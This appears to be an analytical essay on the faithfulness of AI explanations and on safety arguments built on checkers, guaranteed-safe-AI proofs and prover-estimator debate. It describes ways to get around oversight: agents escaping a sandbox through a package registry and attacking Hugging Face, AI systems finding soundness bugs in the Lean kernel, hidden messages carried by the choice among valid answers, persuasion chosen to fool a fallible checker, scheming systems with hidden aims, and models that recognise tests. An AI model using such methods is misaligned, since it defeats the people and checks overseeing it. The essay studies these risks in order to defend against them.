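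In such a case, the chain of thought is close to a post-hoc explanation, because the model reached its answer before writing the chain.

When a model gives the answer that a hint suggested, its output alone can't show whether it switched because of the hint or would have given that answer anyway. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used probes to investigate this in three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They tested the models on four sets of multiple-choice questions and used only chains of thought that didn't mention the hint. A probe applied before the chain predicted a switch about as well as GPT-5-nano detected one by reading the whole chain, and a probe applied after the chain did better than GPT-5-nano.

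This means the models' internal activations held information about the hint's influence that GPT-5-nano couldn't get from the text. GPT-5-nano is a small model, so a stronger reader might get more. The probes also had the advantage of being trained on labeled examples of what they were meant to detect.

They could also recover which option the hint had named, with more than 86% accuracy in two of the models, even when the model had rejected the hint. Information can be present without affecting the output, as with the "over 65" state in the hospital's System B.

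### When the written steps do some of the work

The last row of the table, on deciding whether a conclusion follows, looks different from the others. Gemma 2 9B did much better on this task with a chain, and the probe was less accurate. The probe was weaker still in the other four models, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.78. Cox and colleagues infer that the models worked out these answers while writing.

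A network has a fixed number of layers in each forward pass, so it plausibly does some of the work on a problem with many steps in the text it writes. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, found signs of this in Qwen 3-4B, which had to judge whether requests to a music assistant were hateful or harmful. They inserted a flawed step halfway through the model's chain of thought and tracked an internal pattern linked to safety. The pattern soon recovered in "easy" cases but stayed different for several steps in "hard" ones.

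However, the study defined hard cases as those in which inserted errors made the model's answers worse. It is not very surprising that these errors also changed the internal numbers from which the model produced those answers. The study shows where the effect appears, but not how often difficult questions make a model depend on its chain of thought.

Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought can be a necessary part of the computation on hard tasks, and recommend judging faithfulness task by task. They also describe evidence that the text may help for reasons other than its meaning. Pfau and colleagues added filler such as dots and got models to solve problems they had previously failed, particularly after suitable training. The dots contain no information about the problem, but each one gives the network another forward pass. A chain could therefore be necessary for the answer even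 if its words don't describe how the network found it.

Even when a model's written reasoning affects its answer, a later explanation may leave that reasoning out. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, a 2026 paper, gives its main finding in the title. It tested whether a model would follow a thought inserted into its chain of thought and then admit doing so. One inserted thought was that the model should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had adopted his name.

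### Explanations that help predict a model

The evidence is more encouraging on whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain their answers. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a similar patient who differed in at most two recorded features. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it.

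Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the explanation has added 5 of a possible 20 percentage points, so its score is 25%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Explanations improved predictions for every model, with scores from 11% to 36.5% and accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

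To test whether any sensible medical explanation would help as much, the researchers also used explanations by other models that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations were more useful, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues see this as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but there could be a simpler reason. If a model gives too much weight to cholesterol, the same error could appear in its explanation and in its next diagnosis, without the model having examined how it reached either.

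Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predicting models got the next case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve into four women. Its explanation cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the four men.

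This design tests only the grade of the causal standard that requires correct predictions about new inputs. The hospital's System B would do very well on this test because the dosing rule predicts its doses, even though the system looks them up in a table.

### Testing the tests

Each of these methods uses something observable as a proxy for faithfulness, because nobody knows how the large models reach their answers. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) states that there is no gold standard for faithfulness without that knowledge. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, it also expresses doubt that human judges can make up for the missing knowledge.

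*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tried to validate its metrics by checking whether they reproduced an existing ranking of two models. The researchers had ranked the models by how openly their chains acknowledged influences. One metric, which measures how much the answer shifts when the chain is removed, clearly distinguished the models but ranked them in the opposite order. The researchers concluded that the metric was unreliable. But their ranking was based on acknowledgment, which Zaman and Srivastava think is an incomplete measure.

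*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) used human labels as its reference. In one pooled estimate, a judge had an AUC of 0.679, which is better than guessing but would miss many unfaithful explanations. According to the paper's subtitle, metrics fail to detect unfaithfulness where models are wrong, which is where users most need detection. The paper also reports that the benchmark's documentation gave meanings for the label codes that didn't match the data. The labels were usable, but anyone who relied on the documentation would have misread them.

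A hand-built network, like the 34-neuron one that Geiger and colleagues used, computes its answers by a known method. A metric that failed on such a network would be hard to defend, but passing wouldn't guarantee that it works on a language model, where the computation is far messier.

### Right answers with bad arguments

An experiment on the justificatory standard must grade the argument separately from the answer. Most of the studies above don't do this, because they test whether the chain of thought mentions an influence, not whether its reasoning is good.

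AI models sometimes reach right answers through bad arguments. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 to find the perimeter without acknowledging the error. They also cite work by Arcuschin and colleagues on problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for students. The models occasionally made nonsensical leaps and still gave the correct solution. However, "occasionally" doesn't specify how often this happened, and a model that partly remembers an answer from training could get it right after almost any argument.

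About 39% of the right answers came without a valid proof in the first network that Amit and colleagues trained to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers. This is the closest thing we have to a rate at which AI systems give right answers without valid justifications, but it comes from one narrow task with a perfect checker, so we can't apply it to a language model's arguments about medicine or law.

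Cox and colleagues graded a model's arguments, but only after pushing it into a wrong answer. They used GPT-5-mini to check whether each chain of reasoning contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed. In some chains, the model invented a fact, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and argued correctly from it. In others, it stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. A check of the logic would catch only the second kind of error, because catching the first also requires knowing the relevant facts, such as which sport Messi plays.

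### Systems that are built to output theories

Most of these experiments examine a model that picks an answer and writes some text around it. A system could instead be required to state its theory first and let a separate program calculate the prediction. Young mentions an early version by Lyu and colleagues, in which a language model translates a question into Python or another formal language and a program then computes the answer. The last step is faithful by construction, because the answer comes from the code.

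We can infer little about that step from the acknowledgment rates for ordinary chains of thought, and we can't infer from them how often the theories would be true. The studies that looked inside models for early answers used models with at most 9 billion weights, so they don't show what a much larger system does while it composes a theory.

The giraffe estimates show a problem that such a design would not remove. Claude's final answer of 36 million was the product of two assumed numbers, 300 spots per giraffe and 120,000 giraffes. A separate program doing the multiplication would have got the same result, because the bet had its effect earlier, when the model settled on 300 spots instead of 450. To notice that, someone would need independent evidence about how many spots a giraffe has, or a second estimate from the same model with the terms of the bet reversed.

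## Safety arguments for which a valid justification is enough

A zoologist with a reliable count of giraffe spots could judge Claude's estimate of 36 million without knowing that there was a bet. Some safety arguments depend on this kind of independence. They claim that people can safely use an AI system's output, wherever it came from, provided someone can check the grounds for it. The argument has three premises:

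1. People use an output only if a checker accepts its justification.
2. The checker is sound, so it never accepts a bad justification.
3. The checker confirms everything that the user relies on.

If all three premises are true, the user can rely on every output that gets through. None of the premises is about how the system produced the output, so the conclusion holds whether the system is careful, careless or trying to deceive people. So the explanation only has to meet the justificatory standard.

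### Getting around the checker, or through it

The argument fails if an output can affect the world without passing the checker. In July 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents on hacking tasks in an isolated test environment. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) recounts how the agents got out through a package registry, the one component with limited internet access, and how about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kang and Kim point out that a monitor blocks only what passes through it. A hospital would have the same problem if its dosing system could send instructions straight to an infusion pump. Rejected outputs can also have an effect, because a pharmacist may remember a persuasive explanation after rejecting it.

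Even good proof checkers can accept invalid proofs. Lean uses a small program called the kernel to check proofs. According to Kang and Kim, one release of Lean in 2026 fixed a soundness bug that an OpenAI model had helped to find, and a later release that year fixed three more that AI systems had exposed by deliberately attacking the kernel. An OpenAI agent used one of these bugs to prove a contradiction in two different ways, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

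A mathematician's honest mistake is unlikely to trigger such a bug, but a system that searches for anything the kernel will accept might well find it. So a checker can be sound enough for one source but not for another, and its users would then have to consider again where a proof came from. Kang and Kim list three ways to reduce the risk: rechecking each proof with an independent program, proving the kernel correct, and keeping the kernel small enough for people to inspect.

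Even a flawless kernel would depend on its axioms being consistent, and no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. But all of mathematics rests on assumptions like this one, so it would be odd to reject an AI's proof on those grounds alone. The premise that the checker confirms everything the user relies on usually causes more trouble.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of designs that follow this argument closely. Each design has three parts besides the AI system itself:

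- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

The best guarantee is a proof that the system will never violate the specification. A proven upper limit on the probability of a violation is weaker but still useful. The proposal does not depend on how the AI system was built, and the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the system's internals.

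The hospital's imaginary drug shows how such a proof works. Suppose that the 70 kg patient takes 70 mg every day. According to the world model, her body removes at least half of the drug in it between one dose and the next. The safety specification is that she must never have 150 mg or more in her body. The AI system claims that the daily dose is safe and offers the number 140 as its witness. The verifier checks three things:

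- After the first dose she has 70 mg in her body, which is no more than 140.
- If she has at most 140 mg after one dose, at most 70 mg remains a day later, and the next dose brings it to at most 140 again.
- 140 is less than 150.

Together, these show that she will stay below 150 mg however long the treatment lasts. Kang and Kim call a property like "at most 140 mg" an invariant, and say that safety proofs usually take this form. No finite series of tests could show the same thing, because each test covers only the days it lasts. The proof is also valid regardless of who thought of the number 140.

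Realistic proofs are far longer, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one. They also think such guarantees could help parties who distrust each other cooperate, as inspections did under nuclear treaties.

### The proof is only as good as the world model

Now suppose the patient's kidneys are weaker than the model assumes, and her body removes only 40% of the drug each day. The table gives the amount in her body just after each dose.

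| Dose | Most that the world model allows | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 mg | 70 mg |
| 2 | 105 mg | 112 mg |
| 3 | 122.5 mg | 137.2 mg |
| 4 | 131.3 mg | 152.3 mg |

Her drug level becomes toxic on the fourth day, although the proof contains no mistake. Checking the proof again with any number of independent programs would not help her. Only evidence such as blood tests can show whether a patient's body removes half the drug in a day.

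If an AI system also wrote the world model, the world model is its stated theory, and the proof does not support that theory. Dalrymple and colleagues expect to need AI to write the model in complex settings such as the economy, where engineers couldn't write an accurate enough one by hand. They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can read comes near the bottom, and models that human experts have fully audited come higher. The highest levels include models proved to follow from the laws of physics. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes such models among its research areas but describes them as challenging to construct.

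Andrew Dickson has objected that proofs about AI systems will only ever concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the approach, quotes this objection and replies that a model can be inexact and still be right. For example, the claim that a patient's body removes at least half of the drug is true whether the body removes 50%, 60% or 90%, so the proof holds for all such patients.

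The defence applies the same idea to viruses. It is impossible to simulate the body well enough to predict the exact course of an infection. But to guarantee that a virus can't infect people, it might be enough to show that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. A DNA synthesis company that used this rule would turn away some harmless orders, including useful gene therapies.

The dosing example has a similar drawback. To protect patients with weak kidneys, the hospital could assume the body removes only 40% of the drug each day. The daily dose would then have to be below 60 mg, because 60 mg a day builds up towards 60 ÷ 0.4 = 150 mg. Patients with healthy kidneys would get less than they need. If the hospital assumed nothing about how fast the body removes the drug, it couldn't prove any daily dose safe.

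One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that cautious models could be both true and strong enough to be useful. This objection is too strong for software, since programmers have proved important properties of a small operating system kernel called seL4, but it is much more plausible for systems that deal with people. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* itself recommends the approach for fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids, and not for chatbots.

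Engineers can also watch for signs that the model is wrong. In the table, the patient has 112 mg in her body after the second dose, but the model's upper limit is 105 mg. A blood test that day would reveal the error two days before she was in danger, and the hospital could stop the treatment. This works only if the error shows up before the harm and there is a safe alternative. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a self-driving car can't simply switch off its controller on a motorway.

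They also give a simple way to allow for a doubtful model. If the model has a chance of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a system with a proof of safety over $n$ steps should stay safe with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With a daily chance of 0.1%, this is 97% over a month but only 69% over a year. They suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must stop unless it passes the verifier again.

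But the number $\epsilon$ has to come from evidence about the world, and it may differ between systems. A system that searches millions of plans for one that the model scores highly may find a plan that scores well because the model is wrong about it. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this problem for safety specifications, where a rough stand-in for "harm" may work in normal situations and fail once a capable system optimizes against it. An error rate measured on ordinary plans would then be too low for plans that a powerful system selected.

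### A theory that scientists test for themselves

An AI system's theory can also be useful to people who don't believe it yet. Suppose the system proposes that kidney function, not age, determines how much of the drug a patient can tolerate. A pharmacologist can test this by giving low doses to 70-year-olds with strong and weak kidneys and measuring how much of the drug stays in their blood. If the results fit the theory and not the age rule, she has evidence for it that doesn't depend on the system, just as the evidence for benzene's ring structure doesn't depend on Kekulé's dream.

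Here the experiment is the checker, and it is never perfectly sound. Kang and Kim point out that the true probability of an event depends on facts about the world, whereas whether something is a proof depends only on definitions. The pharmacologist's results could be a fluke, or they could hold only for patients like hers.

She can still keep the origin of the theory from mattering much, if she takes some care:

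- She tests the theory on new patients. The system may have tried thousands of theories on the old records and reported the one that happened to fit.
- She chooses the test herself. A system that chose it could pick one that its theory would pass even if it were false.
- She makes sure that the experiment is safe even if the theory is wrong. This is why she starts with low doses. If the theory is that a new compound is harmless, the test may be the most dangerous part.

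A system that tests its own hypotheses is a different case, because people then have to trust its testing as well as its ideas.

### Steering people with true claims

An AI system can influence people by choosing which justified claim to give them. Suppose a dozen treatment plans all meet the hospital's safety specification, and the system always recommends the one that earns the most for a particular drug company. Every recommendation comes with a valid proof that it is safe, so the pharmacist accepts them all and the company profits.

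In a 2010 blog post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a more alarming version. He imagined a hostile genie in a bottle, far cleverer than any human. Its owner asks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and filters out every message that isn't a valid proof. But a valid proof can be written in many ways, and the genie could choose one that also contained a threat or a manipulative message.

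The size of this problem depends on how many answers the checker would accept. A choice among $N$ acceptable answers can carry up to $\log_2 N$ bits of information. If a system can choose among about a million acceptable designs, it can encode about 20 bits of arbitrary information in its choice. Over a thousand such choices, it can encode about 20,000 bits, enough for a few pages of compressed text.

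These cases don't show that any of the accepted claims are false. The hospital can still rely on each plan being safe, but not on it being the best one for the patient, because the proof doesn't cover that. The objection is therefore to the premise that the checker confirms everything the user relies on. There are three main replies.

People can limit a system's influence by fixing the question in advance. If the hospital asks for the cheapest plan that meets the specification, the system can no longer favor an expensive one or change the subject. But people can only fix a question if they know what matters to them. The hospital may not think to ask about a side effect that the specification leaves out, and a system that knows about it can answer correctly without mentioning it. If the system helped write the question, it also had some influence over what was asked.

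**Requiring a unique answer.** *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that the system should prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. The system then has at most one bit of influence, because it can only give that answer or decline. If it were asked for the two prime factors of 8051, it could answer "83 × 97" or "97 × 83", and the order could carry one bit. Asking for the smaller prime factor removes that choice, because only 83 is correct.

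Christiano suggested a procedure for getting a unique proof. The owner asks one genie for a one-character proof, the next for a two-character proof, and so on until a genie succeeds. He then works out a proof of that length one character at a time, always taking the alphabetically earliest character for which a genie can supply a proof. The result should be the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, so no genie chose it.

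The scheme is vulnerable when a genie answers "no", because the filter can confirm that a proof is valid but not that a genie who offered no proof had none to offer. Christiano relied on threats to keep the genies honest. Commenters replied that the genies, even without communicating, might all hold back until the shortest proof on offer carried a harmful message. Christiano disputed this at first but later added a note that the scheme doesn't work at all. A secure scheme would need a proof of uniqueness, because a system's failure to produce an alternative doesn't show that none exists.

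Relying on proofs that an answer is unique has two problems. First, most practical tasks, such as designing a bridge, have many good answers, and a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how much economically valuable work would allow proofs of uniqueness. Second, the only answer to a badly chosen question may be harmful. Christiano's example was that almost all cancer cures might also wipe out humanity.

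One safeguard is to limit how much information a system can send. Christiano's filter reported only whether a genie had succeeded, and always after exactly ten minutes so that the timing carried no message. The defence of guaranteed safe AI proposes a looser version, capping how much information the choice of answer can contain. Both make it hard to smuggle out a long message, but one bit is enough to steer a decision. A system that can prove two drugs safe could supply only one of the proofs, and the hospital would then prescribe that drug.

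A hospital could guard against this last trick by not treating the missing proof as evidence against the second drug. Kang and Kim prove that this caution is necessary in general. They consider any program that proposes candidate proofs, tests each with a perfect checker and stops after a limited number. Its "yes" is always right because a valid proof justifies it, but its "no" has no such justification and will be wrong for infinitely many provable statements, however good the program's guesses are.

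### When the checker makes mistakes

Nobody has a perfect checker for claims about medicine, law or most of science. Bayes' rule shows why the source of an argument then starts to matter. Let $p$ be the share of the system's claims that are true, $a$ the chance that a true claim passes the check, and $b$ the chance that a false one does. The probability that a claim is true, given that it passed, is

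$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

In a trial with arguments that contained ordinary mistakes, the pharmacist passed 5% of the false claims. If half the system's claims are true and she passes 90% of those, she would pass 450 true claims and 25 false ones out of 1,000, so a claim that passes has a 95% chance of being true.

Now suppose that someone selected the arguments for their power to persuade, and the pharmacist passes half of the false claims. She would still pass 450 true claims, but also 250 false ones, so a claim she passes would have only a 64% chance of being true. She is as careful as before, but her 5% error rate depended partly on the arguments in the trial.

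It doesn't take much selection to do this. If a false claim has a 5% chance of passing with any one argument, and the system can try 14 independent arguments, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51$$

The system could make these attempts openly, by resubmitting the claim until it passes, or privately, by testing drafts on a good imitation of the pharmacist. Training can have the same effect without any plan to deceive. If developers reward a system whenever a human accepts its arguments, they select for arguments that humans accept, including some bad ones.

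The formula also implies that the source doesn't matter if $b$ is zero for every possible source, since a pass then guarantees that the claim is true, whatever the other numbers are. If $b$ is merely small for every source, the share of true claims still matters. For example, if only 1% of a system's claims are true and $b$ is 5%, a claim that passes has a 15% chance of being true.

A checker that makes random choices can reduce $b$ by repeating the check. If a false claim has at most a 5% chance of passing each time, it has at most a 0.0125% chance of passing three independent checks. In the example with 1% true claims, a claim that passed all three would have a 98% chance of being true. Human checkers don't get the same benefit, because an argument that fools one pharmacist is likely to fool another.

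### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate as a different way to help a fallible judge. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human decides which one won. A false argument then has to persuade the judge despite a rival that has a reason to expose it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. One AI system writes the change, and another reviews it and claims that a particular function gives a wrong result. The first system defends the function step by step, and the dispute narrows to how a library behaves, then to which version of the library the company uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

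This narrowing gives debate its power. Suppose the debaters disagree about a calculation with a million steps. One debater states what the result was halfway through, and the other picks the half that it thinks contains an error. After about 20 rounds of this, only one step is left, and the judge can check it. Irving and his colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power could settle very hard problems this way. But their proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the error.

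Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in experiments. In her example, a dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two huge primes. The debater divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number isn't prime, so one of the ten claims must be false. But the honest debater would have to factor the number to find out which, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for large enough numbers. If it guesses a range each round, and the dishonest debater splits that range into ten again, its chance of guessing right six times in a row is one in a million.

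One solution is to make the debater write out the whole argument in steps a human could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras worked out such a protocol in 2024, but it gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that nobody has to produce the full argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover makes a claim and breaks it into subclaims. The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw, only to give probabilities for which subclaims are true. The prover then picks a subclaim and states whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, a human judges a small claim directly, and the prover receives

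$$a\,(o - p)$$

where $p$ is the estimator's probability and $o$ is 1 if the human finds the claim true and 0 if not. The number $a$ is 1 if the prover called the probability too low, −1 if it called it too high, and 0 if it accepted it. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In earlier rounds, the estimator's new probabilities take the place of the human's verdict, so it pays for being inconsistent.

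In Barnes's example, the estimator runs the fast test and gives almost no probability to the claim that the number is prime. It predicts that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, with a 10% chance for each, so each subclaim that a range contains no factor has a 90% probability of being true. Suppose the prover picks a range at random and says 90% is too low, and the human can check that range. The prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages to zero. It also gets almost none of the reward given at the start for agreeing with the estimator's first probability, so it can't benefit from a flaw that neither side can find.

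An honest prover can gain if the estimator is wrong. For example, if the estimator assigns only a 50% probability to a subclaim that the prover knows is true, the prover says this is too low and gains 0.5 when the human confirms the subclaim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator in this game can match any dishonest prover, on average, with not much more computation than the prover uses. They also prove that an honest prover can win if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims lead to only small doubts about the conclusion. Formally, an argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\epsilon$ chance of being wrong.

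For example, the claim that most studies find a drug effective is fairly stable. If two thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be flawed to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. With a 5% doubt about each study, the doubt about the conclusion is at most 20%. But in an argument with ten steps that all have to be right, $\rho$ is 10, and the same 5% doubts could add up to 50%. Long mathematical proofs are the extreme case. An honest prover with only an unstable argument will lose, so the protocol rejects some correct answers to avoid accepting false ones.

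The original theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected it, and joined the paper as authors in its July 2026 version. The corrected results still need several assumptions:

- The honest prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its own argument.
- The human's judgments in the last round are correct. Systematic human errors remain an open problem.
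- Each claim breaks into only a few subclaims. The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.
- Training leads the two systems to play the game close to optimally.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. If the assumptions hold, a prover that has learned to play well gives the right answer to most questions of the kind it trained on, but the judge may still be wrong about any particular debate. Debate therefore depends more on how a system was trained than a proof checker does. A user of a debate-trained system has to believe that its training succeeded and that her question resembles the training questions. But she doesn't need to know how the system reached its answer, so she can still do without a causally faithful explanation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge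 that debaters might hide information in their choice of subclaims, which is the selection problem again.

### The conditions

An explanation that only meets the justificatory standard is enough for a safety argument if all of the following hold:

- The system can affect people and equipment only through outputs that the checker has accepted.
- The checker rarely or never accepts a false claim from any source, including one that looks for the checker's weaknesses. Unless it never does, the user also needs some idea of how many of the system's claims are true.
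- The checker gets the facts of the case, and any evidence the explanation might have left out, from somewhere other than the system.
- The accepted claim covers everything that the user relies on. If it depends on a world model, there is independent evidence for the model, and someone watches for signs that it has stopped being accurate.
- The system's choice among acceptable answers can't do serious harm, either because there is only one such answer or because the specification rules out the harmful ones.
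- Nobody treats the system's silence as evidence.

The factors of 8051 easily meet these conditions, as long as the user asks for the smaller factor to be listed first. A daily dose with a proof nearly meets them if the hospital measures how fast each patient's body removes the drug. A fluent paragraph read by a tired pharmacist at the end of her shift fails the condition about the checker, so the hospital would need to know more about where it came from.

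## Safety arguments that need a causally faithful explanation

The hospital's doctors read the same explanations as the pharmacist, but not to check individual doses. They want to know whether the system has begun to choose drugs for some reason other than the patient's good, how it will treat patients unlike the ones it has seen, and whether it has noticed a danger it isn't reporting. People who try to answer such questions from a stated theory usually rely on one of four arguments:

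| Argument | What people can see | What they have to assume | What they conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden aim | The stated reasons are harmless. | Those reasons produced the outputs. | No harmful aim is steering the system. |
| Extrapolation | The theory gives safe outputs in new situations. | The system's outputs there will match the theory. | The system will be safe there. |
| Repair | Someone has corrected an error in the theory. | The outputs follow the corrected theory. | The behavior has improved too. |
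| Completeness | The theory mentions no danger. | The system states everything it uses. | The system has found no sign of danger. |

A careful reader can establish the claims in the second column from the theory itself. The third column lists assumptions about the system, and all four can be false even if the theory justifies every output so far. The arguments don't all need the same degree of causal faithfulness, though, and one needs surprisingly little.

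### No hidden aim

Developers worry that an AI system might hide its real abilities and objectives and covertly pursue goals they didn't intend, which Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) calls scheming. They would find it reassuring to read the system's reasons and see no sign of scheming in them.

The system described earlier always picks, from a dozen safe treatment plans, the one that earns the most for a particular drug company. Its explanations make true claims about the patient's kidneys, her weight and the trials, and these are good reasons to think the plan is safe. But they don't explain why the system chose this plan over the other eleven, which are just as safe. The system chose it to maximize the company's profit, a harmful aim that the explanations leave out.

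Much of the explanation may be causally faithful, since the system may really have used the kidney test to rule out dangerous plans before it compared profits. The argument therefore needs the highest grade of faithfulness, an explanation that leaves out nothing else that matters. Such an explanation doesn't need much detail. The doctors would learn what they need to know from "I chose the most profitable of twelve safe plans," without seeing any of the arithmetic.

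The explanation also has to cover influences that are currently inactive. The hospital's System C cuts doses only when the pharmacy is short of the drug, so a complete explanation of a dose given when there is no shortage can leave shortages out. A hidden aim could likewise have no effect until the system has an opportunity to act on it.

If the doctors already suspect a particular aim, they can test for it without any explanation. They could swap the manufacturers' names on otherwise identical plans and see whether the recommendation follows the name. They could also count. If the manufacturer made no difference and the system chose at random among the safe plans, the chance that it would pick the same company's plan for five patients in a row is

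$$\left(\tfrac{1}{12}\right)^5 = \frac{1}{248{,}832}$$

That plan might be the best one for all five patients, so the swap is the better test. But both methods work only for aims that someone has thought of, so to rule out any others, the doctors need a complete explanation or some other way to examine the system.

### Extrapolation

Claude's account of carrying the 1 justifies the answer 95, and column addition works for numbers of any length. But the account doesn't tell us whether Claude will add two 30-digit numbers correctly, because Claude apparently adds in another way, which may be less reliable for long numbers. This problem matters only to people who want to stop checking each new sum because they trust Claude's account.

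They may not need to look inside the system. To rely on the dosing rule as a forecast, the hospital only needs the system's doses to match the rule's doses, and it can test this directly. Suppose it picks 3,000 patients at random and finds no disagreement. If the true rate of disagreement were $p$, the chance of this result would be

$$(1-p)^{3000}$$

which equals 5% when $p$ is about 0.001. A higher rate would have produced at least one disagreement more than 95% of the time. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the system departs from the rule in at most about 0.1% of cases.

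Systems A and B would both pass, at least for whole-number weights and ages. For extrapolation within the tested range, the theory only needs to predict outputs on new inputs, which is one of the lowest grades of causal faithfulness.

The bound may still be too loose, because a rate of 0.1% allows up to 1,000 unexpected doses in a million. To lower the bound to one in a million, the hospital would need about three million cases without a disagreement.

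The bound also applies only to cases drawn the same way as the test cases. If the hospital ran its test while stock was normal, System C would agree with the rule on all 3,000 patients and then disagree on every patient during a shortage. Testing over a longer period might not help. If shortages affect one patient in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing no such patient.

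The test can still give a limit if the mix of cases changes modestly. Suppose a second hospital has older patients, but no kind of patient is more than five times as common there as in the test. Then the disagreement rate there can be at most five times as high, so the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. If the second hospital treats children and the test included none, there is no such multiplier, so the 3,000 cases give no limit for the children.

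Testing differs from use in a less obvious way when a system can recognize a test. Even if the test patients are perfectly representative, the system's situation during the test is not the same as its situation in use. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognize that they are being tested and to set thresholds that block further progress.

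Some knowledge of a system's mechanism helps engineers predict how it will handle inputs that nobody can test in advance. If they know that System A multiplies every weight by 2, they have a reason to expect the right dose for a patient heavier than any in the test. They have no such reason with System B, because its table may not contain an entry for her. But the evidence about A's mechanism came from ordinary patients, so the engineers have to assume that the same parts will work the same way for unusual ones. That assumption is safe for a calculator but riskier for a neural network, whose parts may respond differently to inputs far from its training data.

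### Repair

Suppose new trials show that patients need the lower dose from the age of 61, not 66. Someone changes "over 65" to "over 60" in the explanation on the hospital's screen. The new explanation is a better justification for lower doses, but the doses A and B give don't change, because neither system uses the text on the screen.

From A's explanation, an engineer at least knows what to look for. A has one age check, and changing it corrects the dose for every patient aged 61 to 65. Changing B's "over 65" state would not affect any dose, so she would have to rewrite the table entries for those five ages, 555 of them if the table covers weights from 40 to 150 kg. So the repair argument needs an explanation of how internal states produce the output, not just one that predicts the output or names states that exist.

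Engineers can also build a system so that it uses its stated theory to produce its answers. In XPLAIN, someone could correct a principle in the medical knowledge base and have the automatic programmer rewrite the digitalis adviser. If a language model writes its theory as code and a separate program runs that code, correcting the code changes the answer.

However, this guarantees only that the correction gets through the last step. Claude's estimate of 36 million giraffe spots came from multiplying 300 spots per giraffe by 120,000 giraffes. If a zoologist changes 300 back to 450, the program will output 54 million. But if the system then rewrites the rest of the theory and still favors an answer below 40 million because of the bet, it could reduce the number of giraffes to 88,000, which gives 39.6 million. The zoologist corrected a false claim but left its cause, the bet, in place. A lasting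 repair has to address that cause, so the explanation must include it.

Developers usually correct neural networks by training them further, which makes the problem worse. If a developer rewards a system whenever its stated theory looks right, the training may improve the theory without changing the outputs. Rewarding a chain of thought that looks right carries the same risk. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score its work during training. This is meant to avoid teaching models to evade the people or programs that monitor that reasoning.

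After any repair, the hospital can test the new doses. If it relies on those results rather than the corrected text, it is making the extrapolation argument again, with all the limits of a random sample.

### Completeness and latent knowledge

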